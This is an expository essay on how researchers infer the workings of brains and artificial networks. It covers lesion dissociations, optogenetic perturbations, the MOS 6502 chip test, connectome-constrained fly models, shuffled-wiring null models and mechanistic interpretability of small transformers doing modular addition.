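When brain damage leaves a person unable to do one task but still able to do another, the result is called a single dissociation. The damaged region seems necessary for the lost task, but it may also contribute to the spared one, which may simply be easier. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with an injured knee who can walk but not run. Walking also uses the knee but demands less of it.

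A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two people who had trouble reading after brain damage. KT could read all regular and made-up words, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists inferred that reading uses two separate components, or modules, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

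Some apparent double dissociations have a simpler explanation. Take these invented scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 60% |
| Patient B | 20% | 40% |

Suppose patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does better on task 2 than on task 1, but B scores lower than A on both. Both tasks may use a single system that is more damaged in B, if task 1 is easy for a healthy system but performance on it collapses quickly once the damage is severe. This explanation would fail if B scored higher than A on task 2, at 80% for example, because more damage shouldn't make anyone better at a task. Patients KT and WB are a case of this stronger kind, in which each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks.

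Even a double dissociation doesn't guarantee separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial network that pronounced words by way of their meaning. The network had no separate components for concrete words such as "cup" and abstract words such as "loss", yet some damaged copies had more trouble with concrete words and others with abstract ones. Letters activated a rough pattern of meaning, which a loop of "clean-up" connections then moved towards the meaning of a known word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the loop. Damage to the loop mostly impaired concrete words, and damage to the pathway from the letters mostly impaired abstract words, but random damage in either place could also produce the opposite deficit.

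Malharin and colleagues repeated this in a simpler network that linked letters directly to 113 features of meaning. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks to simulate 100 patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. When they damaged the connections between letters and meaning, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to connections within the meaning layer almost always impaired concrete words more. The typical effect of a lesion therefore depended on its location, but a researcher who picked two patients with opposite deficits could have wrongly inferred that the network had separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

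*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this point statistically. In a network with a single mechanism, the apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose brain damage hurts two abilities equally on average, and the difference between a patient's two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 will score more than 20 points worse on the first ability than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. A journal that publishes only striking cases will therefore be able to report many double dissociations.

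Bullinaria thinks that he and Plaut differ more in how they use words than in what they conclude. In his own simulations, networks in which every part contributed to every task produced only single dissociations, once he had excluded chance effects in small networks and differences in how often items occurred in training. Regular words survived damage better than irregular ones, as they did in KT. Plaut's network had distinct sets of connections that served concrete and abstract words to different degrees, which could be called a weak form of modularity. This seems fair, but it means that a double dissociation is not enough to show that there are modules with one job each, which is what some psychologists had used it to find.

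Psychologists can still learn from dissociations by comparing them with particular models. A single network that reads by general spelling patterns can explain KT's deficit fairly easily, but WB's inability to read made-up words is hard for some such networks to reproduce. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that deficits have to be judged case by case, because no general rule leads from double dissociations to the structure of the mind.

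### Silencing and stimulating

By silencing or stimulating neurons, experimenters can choose where and when to change brain activity, which they cannot do with strokes and injuries. They can also compare trials with and without the change in the same animal. These experiments can distinguish between circuits that would be indistinguishable from any recording.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2025), give an example with two brain areas, A and B, that are always either both active or both quiet. In one possible circuit, an outside input activates A on 51% of trials, and A activates B. In the other, A and B each independently receive an outside input on 30% of trials, and each activates the other. The chance that at least one input arrives is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so both areas are also active on 51% of trials.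 An experimenter who records only whether the areas are active can't tell the circuits apart, but one who silences B can, because A then stays active on 51% of trials in the first circuit and drops to 30% in the second.

Stimulation tests whether neural activity can drive behaviour. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) applied weak currents to groups of neurons in the middle temporal area while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The monkeys then more often chose the direction to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly. A tuning curve alone can't show such an influence on choice. But the current makes many neurons fire together in a way they may never do naturally, so the experiment leaves open what their normal activity does.

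*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar weakness in silencing. Briefly inactivating rats' motor cortex severely disrupted a precise sequence of movements they had learned, but the skill came back on its own after permanent damage to the same area. In songbirds, briefly silencing an area called Nif ruined the learned song, but the song recovered within days after Nif was permanently destroyed.

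Such a recovery could happen because another area learns to perform the lost area's function, but Otchy and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation in the birds. Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that controls song, and silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity. After permanent damage to Nif, this disturbance faded over the same days as the song returned.

For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire when its total input exceeds 12. It receives a steady input of 10 from one area and, at the right moment in the song, an extra 4 from elsewhere. If an experimenter silences the first area, only the 4 remains and the neuron never fires, even though that area carried no information about timing. If the neuron's threshold then drifts down to 3, it fires at the right moment again. Brief silencing can therefore make an area look more important than it is, while permanent damage can make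 it look less important because the brain has had time to adapt.

### The microprocessor as a test

Jonas and Kording tried many of these methods on the MOS 6502, the game-playing chip described earlier. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic on them. A good method should lead towards this description.

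Jonas and Kording damaged a transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of the three games. As described earlier, damaging most transistors either made no difference or stopped every game. Of the rest, 200 stopped two games when damaged and 186 stopped just one. If one transistor is essential only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, they form a double dissociation, even though the chip has no part specific to either game. A transistor that is stuck on may also disturb its neighbours, much as silencing Nif disturbed HVC.

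Analysing the wiring revealed more about the chip than damaging it did. Jonas and Kording took a part of the chip with three registers and used a program to sort its transistors into types by their connections. One type held information in step with the chip's clock, two others mostly reversed signals, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. Jonas and Kording stress that the chip has only one physical kind of transistor and that the types don't explain how it works. That is true, but the types do match real roles in the circuit.

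The recordings showed patterns similar to those seen in brains. Some transistors' switching varied with the brightness of the last pixel, probably because brightness differs between stages of the game. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated them all as independent was badly wrong about how many would switch together. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity within regions of the chip and found region-specific rhythms. Neuroscientists study similar rhythms for clues about how brain areas communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation.

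They also estimated which regions influence each other, using Granger causality, in which X counts as influencing Y if adding X's past to Y's past improves predictions of Y. The method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores results, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about the last operation. But it also suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator on the registers. Granger causality measures prediction, so a shared cause can look like an influence. If a clock makes X switch now and Y switch a moment later, X predicts Y even though removing X would not affect Y.

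Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose was known. Some of the six matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both variables are real and important, but we learn very little about what a chip does on each tick from knowing that it has a clock.

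A chip differs from a brain in ways that may make it a poor stand-in. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel, and brains can often tolerate the loss of a single cell. Brains also evolved, which is a very different process from a small team designing a chip. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that many of the ways chips and brains differ should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and no noise, and experimenters have complete access to it.

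That reply works well for noise and missing data, but less well for redundancy. If thousands of neighbouring neurons do nearly the same job, averaging over them or silencing them together makes sense. Neighbouring transistors may do different jobs, so an average over them can hide what each one does. The chip is also a general-purpose machine. It reads the rules of Donkey Kong from the game's program in memory, so nobody could find them in its wiring, whereas an animal's learned skills depend on lasting changes in its own brain. This doesn't excuse the methods entirely, since Jonas and Kording were looking for registers and adders, which are in the chip.

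The objection that they chose the wrong behaviours seems stronger. Starting up a video game uses many functions at once, and nobody was playing the games. Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. A researcher could run one program that only adds numbers and another that only copies them, and look for transistors that only the first program needs. Jonas and Kording answer that neuroscientists can't load a program into an animal, and that even simple tasks involve attention, perception and movement. But neuroscientists do compare tasks that differ in one respect, and this study didn't test how well that works. Its results are strong evidence against the hope that standard analyses of enough data will reveal a design by themselves, but much weaker evidence against experiments that start with a hypothesis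 about what the parts might be.

### Predicting a perturbation

Researchers can test such a hypothesis by building it into a model, fitting the model to recordings, and checking whether it predicts how the real circuit responds when disturbed. Sourmpis and colleagues first did this with two simulated circuits, each with two areas of 250 neurons. In one circuit, area A sends signals to area B but gets none back, while in the other, signals go both ways. Without intervention, the two circuits produced nearly identical activity.

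The researchers recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit and fitted two kinds of network to half of them. In the generic kind, any neuron can connect to any other, and a connection can excite or inhibit. The biological kind has four added features:

- Neurons communicate in spikes.
- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.
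- The fitting procedure favours having few connections between areas.

They then simulated optogenetics by stimulating the excitatory or the inhibitory neurons in area B, without refitting anything. The table gives the distance between the activity of area A in the model and in the circuit, so lower is better:

| Model | One-way circuit, no light | One-way circuit, light | Two-way circuit, no light | Two-way circuit, light |
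|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Biological | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Biological without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Biological with long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Biological without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Biological without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The generic model fitted the undisturbed trials slightly better, but it predicted very poorly what happened when the light was on. When the researchers silenced area B, the generic model predicted that area A would respond on every trial, although the true response rate barely changed. Dale's law and local inhibition made the most consistent difference. The effect of spikes was not statistically significant. The error was large without sparse connections, but that estimate is very uncertain.

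It makes sense that these two constraints helped. Experimenters silence an area by stimulating its inhibitory neurons with light. If a model has wrongly given some of those neurons excitatory connections, or inhibitory connections to another area, its first response to the light will be wrong. Recordings made without stimulation don't expose such errors, because other connections can compensate for them. But the simulated circuits also obeyed Dale's law and had only local inhibition, so in this test the biological model had part of the answer built in.

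Sourmpis and colleagues also ran a harder test, using recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout when they heard a sound one second after a touch to a whisker. They fitted their models to 1,500 neurons from six brain areas and predicted how silencing each area at different times would change the chance of a lick. The generic model again fitted the undisturbed data better, but its predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the biological model. Dale's law and local inhibition again explained most of the biological model's advantage.

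That is a modest improvement. The researchers also chose the strength of the simulated light so that their model best matched the mice, so the 16 points are not a pure prediction. The biological model did well for three areas and underestimated the importance of the other three. A model could also pass this test despite errors that the light did not expose. For example, Sourmpis and colleagues suspect that spikes made little difference because the light affected whole areas for a long time, and that spikes would matter more in an experiment that depends on precise timing.

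## Reading wiring diagrams of nervous systems

Dale's law and local inhibition are general rules about how neurons connect. A connectome is much more specific, and researchers can use it to give each neuron in a model the same connections as its counterpart in the animal. A wiring diagram was enough to simulate the MOS 6502 chip, but neurons vary far more than its transistors do, and a connectome contains little information about those differences.

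### What a connectome leaves out

To map a brain, researchers image it in very thin layers with an electron microscope, trace each neuron from layer to layer and count the synapses between every pair. They can often predict from the images which transmitter a neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits its targets. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, argue that even an excellent map of this kind isn't enough to predict what a circuit does. Among the missing properties are:

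- time constants, which set how quickly a neuron's voltage follows its input;
- the strength of each synapse, since two synapses can look alike and behave differently;
- excitability, meaning how easily input makes a neuron fire;
- neuromodulation, the effect of chemicals such as dopamine on how neurons respond, which changes with the animal's state;
- gap junctions, direct electrical links between neurons, which the main fly connectomes don't include.

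Two circuits with the same connectome can respond to opposite directions of motion if their signal delays differ. In a simple example, a left and a right light sensor each make ten synapses onto a third neuron, which fires only when both signals arrive together. A spot of light takes 50 ms to move from one sensor to the other. If the left sensor's signal takes 50 ms longer to arrive than the right sensor's, the third neuron fires when the spot moves from left to right. If the right sensor's signal takes 50 ms longer instead, the neuron fires when the spot moves from right to left.

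Signals can also travel outside the wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded which others responded. The responses differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapses with.

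### Many settings for one rhythm

Biologists call it degeneracy when different sets of parameters produce the same activity. The classic case comes from the stomach of crabs and lobsters, where three kinds of neuron fire one after another in a steady cycle called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a model with one neuron of each kind and seven synapses. They gave each neuron five or six alternative sets of properties and each synapse five or six strengths, then simulated every combination, more than 20 million circuits in all. About 450,000, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals. Circuits with very different settings could have nearly indistinguishable rhythms, so a biologist who measured only the rhythm could rule out most combinations but could not tell which of the rest had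 produced it.

The differences become visible when something disturbs the circuit. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is its gain multiplied by the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold. One neuron has a gain of 2 and a threshold of 5, and another has a gain of 5 and a threshold of 8. With an input of 10, both fire 10 times a second. If a drug reduces the input to 8, the first neuron slows to 6 times a second and the other stops. The same change to the wiring can have quite different effects in two circuits that had been behaving identically. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), a preprint on controlling such circuits, identifies this as the main difficulty.

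### A model of the fly's motion detectors

One way to fill in missing parameters is to assume that a circuit is good at its job. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion:

1. They combined several partial wiring maps into one pattern of connections among 64 cell types, and repeated it across 721 columns, each corresponding to one facet of the eye. This gave 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.
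2. They used data on transmitters and receptors to decide whether each connection excites or inhibits.
3. They assumed that all neurons of a type share the same properties, and that ten synapses between two types are exactly twice as strong as five. This left 734 unknown numbers, consisting of 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages (one large cell type counts as two units) and 604 strengths per synapse, one for each connected pair of types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.
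4. They showed the model film clips and trained these 734 numbers so that it could estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A second network, trained at the same time, turned the model's activity into this estimate. It received only the activity at the present moment, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.
5. They trained 50 such models, which ended up with different parameter values, and concentrated on the ten that did best at the task.

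The researchers trained the models without recordings of neural activity, so they could compare them with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30.

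The models also reproduced the fly's best-known motion detectors. T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark edges, and each type has four subtypes, one for each direction. In the model, a T4 neuron receives fast excitation from one place in the picture and slower inhibition from a place next to it. An edge moving in the preferred direction triggers the excitation first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, which cancels much of the excitation. Recordings from real T4 neurons show the same arrangement. The models got some cells wrong, including Tm4, which provides input to T5. The best models predicted the opposite of its real response to a brief flash.

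### What the wiring and the task each contribute

Lappalainen and colleagues then tested models that kept the full connectome but had the 734 parameters set at random. These models still predicted light and dark preferences accurately but did poorly on the direction of motion. In a simple chain of neurons, each inhibitory connection reverses the preference between light and dark, so the signs of the connections alone determine the result. Detecting direction requires comparing signals over time, which depends on time constants and connection strengths. The score of 32 out of 32 is therefore strong evidence for the wiring, but weaker evidence that training found the right parameters.

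The predictions also depended on how detailed the wiring data were. Models given only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly even after training. Models given the individual connections but no synapse counts could predict how strongly neurons prefer one direction over its opposite, but not which direction they prefer. Predictions of light and dark preference were accurate as long as the researchers supplied the signs of the connections.

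A connectome probably helps most when each neuron connects to few others, because fewer connection strengths are then unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, whose true activity they knew. For each network, they trained a new one on the same task with the same pattern of connections. The activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When they also gave the new network rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model lies between these cases, since synapse counts give relative strengths for neurons of the same types but not absolute ones.

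### Opposite solutions with nearly the same score

Training on a task can still leave several solutions. One subtype of motion detector, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. Lappalainen and colleagues sorted their 50 models by how T4c behaved and found three groups:

| Behaviour of T4c | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
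| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026), a preprint about comparisons of this kind, reports that a network that always predicts no motion scores 5.77. Relative to this baseline, the models with the wrong direction achieved 96% of the improvement that the correct ones did. The correct group performed best, and models with lower error generally had more realistic motion detectors. But a researcher with only a few trained models could easily have chosen the wrong solution.

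Real Mi4 neurons prefer light and real Mi9 neurons prefer dark, and both inhibit T4. The models with downward-preferring T4c neurons reversed these preferences, while the other group with a preferred direction matched them. A recording from T4c is therefore enough to pick out the models that also have Mi4 and Mi9 right, so measuring one cell type can settle questions about others.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined all 50 released models and found larger differences between them. The preprint compares the preferred directions of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each model with those in real flies. Of the 400 directions, 190 were within 45° of the correct one, whereas guessing would give about 100. In the ten models with the best packaged scores, 51 of the 80 directions were within 45°. These figures are compatible with the original results, which mostly concern the best models and the median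 across them, but they mean that a single trained model is a poor guide to the fly.

Dhawan also silenced the output of all T4 and T5 neurons. 40 of the 50 models then failed to detect motion in at least six of eight test clips, as one would expect if these neurons do the same job as in the fly. Two models still detected motion in at least six clips, so their estimates must have relied largely on other cells. However, the network that reads out motion takes input from T4 and T5, among other cells, so silencing them could damage the readout even if the rest of the circuit worked normally.

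To avoid that problem, Dhawan searched for small sets of cell types that could preserve the tuning of T4 and T5 when most other types were silenced. The search succeeded in 25 models. Mi1 was in every successful set and Mi4 was in 17, but much of the rest varied from model to model. Identifying the fly's motion circuit from any one model would therefore be risky.

The choice of task also matters. In *ApproxBrain*, another preprint, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest neurons that would keep a simulated walking circuit working. When they changed only the task, their best solution went from 155 neurons to 149. Excluding the input and motor neurons, which they always kept, the two solutions contained 11 different neurons in total, only 3 of which were in both.

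### Recording a few neurons

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this ambiguity with pairs of simulated networks. The teacher network stands in for the brain. The student network has the same connectome but different neuron and synapse properties, and they trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity, so that the student's activity matches the teacher's even in unrecorded neurons.

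A chain of three neurons roughly illustrates why this can work. A sensor sends its signal to a middle neuron, which multiplies it by an unknown gain a. An output neuron then multiplies the result by an unknown gain b. If the sensor's activity is 1 and the output is 6, the gains could be 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or many other pairs. Recording the middle neuron determines both gains, because its activity is a and the output is ab. Recording the sensor adds nothing, because its activity is 1 whatever the gains are. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can likewise rank neurons by how much recording each one would help.

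In the simulations, the student has the same wiring as the teacher, which is a network of a known kind. A real connectome contains errors, and real neurons are more complicated than any of these models, so a student could match the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the unrecorded ones. Experimenters can check for this by holding back some recordings and testing whether the student predicts them.

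Kording and colleagues would prefer to measure the missing parameters more directly. They propose training a machine-learning system to predict a synapse's strength and a neuron's excitability from images that also show which molecules are present and where. They point out that the parameters in Lappalainen and colleagues' model depend on the assumed task and might need refitting for a different one. They acknowledge a more basic problem with their own proposal, which is that it requires images and electrical measurements from the same pieces of tissue, across hundreds of kinds of synapse and cell, and nobody has a standard collection of such data yet.

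### Running the wiring without training

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) instead used a model without training it. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with about 11.75 million connections. Every neuron had the same threshold and time constant, and every synapse had the same strength, with all values taken from an earlier model of the fly brain. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

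They first stimulated neurons at the start of 15 pathways whose function is known from experiments on flies. A pathway succeeded if it produced the expected response in the real wiring but not in a rewired copy, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners. Seven succeeded. For example, stimulating the sugar sensors activated a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input.

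Two of the seven successes are less convincing than the others. They involve neurons that make a walking fly turn towards the side on which they are active. In the simulation, these neurons increased the drive to the legs on their own side. This met the criterion Minnick and colleagues had set, but it turns their simulated body the wrong way. Real flies turn by shortening their steps on that side, and the simulated network had no background activity to reduce. When the researchers added weak random input to every neuron, the drive on that side fell, though for the best-studied of these neurons the decrease narrowly missed the threshold set in advance.

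The simulation's failures are also informative. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump through a motor neuron. The signal did not get through in the simulation, because the fly relies partly on gap junctions there and the connectome includes only the 13 chemical synapses. The pathway worked once the researchers added an artificial connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

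Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and let it search for the source of a smell in arenas with walls:

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 11% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The mushroom body is the part of the fly's brain that learns about smells. The gap between the real and the rewired network is large, but it is limited evidence about navigation because a hand-written rule works out which side the smell is stronger on and turns the body. The network supplies only a number for how attractive the smell is, the drive to the legs, and a signal for avoiding walls. When the researchers fixed the attractiveness number close to its normal value, the rewired fly reached 2.55 of 3 sources in a simpler arena, up from 0.10. The measured wiring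 is needed to produce a strong approach signal, but the experiment can't show that it computes where to go.

Some of what the connectome does record was also wrong or incomplete. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, respond to a given smell. In the simulation 68% did, and most stayed active after the smell had gone. The software that predicts transmitters had misclassified a large neuron that normally inhibits these cells, so the neuron was excitatory in the model. Correcting this was not enough to solve the problem. The network could learn to avoid a smell, but it learned almost as well when the punishment came without the smell. It linked smell and punishment properly only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. This is a small adjustment for a network of this size, but the researchers could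 not have read the 15% figure off the wiring diagram.

Calling the network untrained also needs a qualification, because its synapse strength came from an earlier brain model. That strength had been chosen so that sugar would activate the mouthpart neuron, and this pathway is one of the seven that succeeded here. Minnick and colleagues didn't retune the strength for their own wiring or for the rewired networks, so the rewired networks ran with a value chosen to work for the real wiring.

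### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

A rewired or shuffled network is a null model, a comparison that lacks the structure whose importance is in question. If the real wiring performs better, researchers often conclude that its structure matters for the function. Liu shows that the conclusion can depend on how they chose the unmeasured parameters, and compares three protocols:

- In P1, researchers tune the parameters until the model with the real wiring works, and then use the same parameters for the shuffled wiring.
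- In P2, they tune each wiring separately and compare the best results.
- P3 is the same as P2, except that they may use only parameters that fit independent measurements from the animal.

Invented scores show how the protocols can disagree. Suppose the only unmeasured parameter is the excitability of one cell type, a score of at least 0.80 counts as working, and recordings show that excitability in the animal is high:

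| Excitability | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.65 |

P1 uses the low and medium settings, where the real wiring works, and the real wiring leads by an average of 0.125. In P2 it leads by 0.15 (0.90 against 0.75). P3 uses only the high setting, where the real wiring trails by 0.10.

P1 can also favour the real wiring when neither wiring is better. Suppose the real and shuffled wirings each score 0.9 on a random half of the settings and 0.5 on the rest, with the two halves chosen independently. If researchers keep only the settings where the real wiring scores 0.9, the shuffled wiring averages 0.7 on them, and the real wiring seems to lead by 0.2. Liu tested for this by labelling one shuffled network as real and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. For all six kinds of shuffling, P1 gave the falsely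 labelled network an average advantage, which ranged from 0.015 to 0.18.

The fly vision model shows this even more clearly. Liu rotated its pattern of connections by 180°, which is like turning the eye upside down. The rotated network should be able to detect motion almost as well as the original, and Liu calculated that its error need be only about 0.07 higher. But with the original parameters and readout, its error rose by 32%. A network whose connections Liu had scrambled in space, destroying their pattern, did only 7% worse than the original. P1 ranked the rotated wiring below the scrambled wiring in all 50 models. Retraining for 20,000 steps from the original parameters reduced the gap but left the ranking wrong in all five models tested.

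Some claims about wiring are well supported. In a model of learning in the mushroom body, separate dopamine neurons carry reward and punishment signals. Mixing up their connections lowered accuracy by 0.22 under P1, 0.40 under P2 and 0.22 under P3. Flies also have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, in which a bump of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. A model of this ring kept its bump in the dark under 42% of the parameter settings with the real wiring, but under none of 400 with either of two kinds of random rewiring. P1 and P2 agree on the compass, but no independent data were available for applying P3.

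A claim about the output of the Kenyon cells is much more fragile. Liu's model learns whether each of 60 smells is good or bad by changing the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons, and its score is how accurately it remembers them at the end. Kenyon cells come in several subtypes, and the shuffle reassigns their output connections without regard to subtype:

| Protocol | Lead of the real wiring | 95% interval |
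|---|---|---|
| P1 | +0.091 | 0.068 to 0.115 |
| P2 | +0.093 | 0.045 to 0.131 |
| P3 | −0.092 | −0.138 to −0.052 |

P3 restricts only one quantity here, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. This subtype makes up 917 of the 5,177 Kenyon cells, or 17.7%. Other researchers have reported that these cells are the most excitable, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the cells that respond to a smell. Liu therefore allowed only settings at or above that share. The real wiring did worse as the share rose, while the shuffled wiring was hardly affected. Tuning the model until the real wiring worked, as in P1, mostly selected settings with a low share. The reversal also appeared when Liu repeated the analysis with new parameter settings and new shuffles, although few of the new settings both had a high share and let the model learn.

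A 2026 imaging study by Chan and colleagues allows a more precise estimate of the α′β′ share of active cells. On average, a smell activated about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of a second subtype with 1,771 cells and 7% of a third with 2,489. That makes about 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so the α′β′ share is 44%. When Liu ran the model with shares around this value, it learned the task under only 1 of 120 parameter settings with the real wiring, compared with about a third of them with the shuffled wiring.

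Real flies learn smells with the real wiring, so Liu takes the failure as a sign that the model is inadequate, not that evolution gave flies worse wiring than chance would. The model may lack a form of inhibition that acts differently on each subtype, or the learning task may differ too much from the conditions in which Chan and colleagues imaged the flies.

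## Reading and decomposing the weights of neural networks

Unlike a connectome, the file of an artificial network's weights contains everything a computer needs to run the network. For a few small networks, researchers have used this file to work out an algorithm that a person can follow.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known early success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. It had about 226,000 weights and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers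 call this delayed improvement grokking.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network puts numbers on a circle and adds their angles:

1. The first weight matrix, the embedding, turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The middle layers combine the two inputs using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
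3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With k = 1, the number 100 is at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°. The two angles add up to 382.3°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 22.3°, which is the angle for 7.

With a single circle, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, and if all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

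Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The embedding had large components at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those. The weights leading from the last hidden layer to the output consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies. Replacing the network's scores with a sum of five cosines reduced the error on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula seems to have left out only noise. The strongest evidence comes from the ablations, in which removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

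Knowing the mechanism also helped explain grokking. During training, the researchers measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies and without them. The circular mechanism grew gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a part of training that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. Someone tracking only accuracy could easily have concluded that the network learned to add suddenly.

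### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that finding circles in a network isn't enough to identify its algorithm. The researchers trained two kinds of one-layer network to add on a clock with 59 hours, and both put the numbers on circles. One was a standard transformer, which added angles as described above. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm. In the other, the researchers kept the attention mechanism constant, which normally controls how much information each position in a transformer takes from the others. The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, and attention can multiply two inputs together. With attention kept constant, the network learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

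The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also make 4, and their midpoint is in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint somewhere on the line from 2 to 8, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and grouping midpoints by their closest line divides the clock face into slices. Finding the closest line requires absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLUs.

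The method has trouble with pairs such as 5 and 11, which also add up to 4 on the clock. They are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The score of the correct answer shrinks by a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which approaches 0 as the two numbers get closer to being opposite. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, compared with 100% for the Clock network with three.

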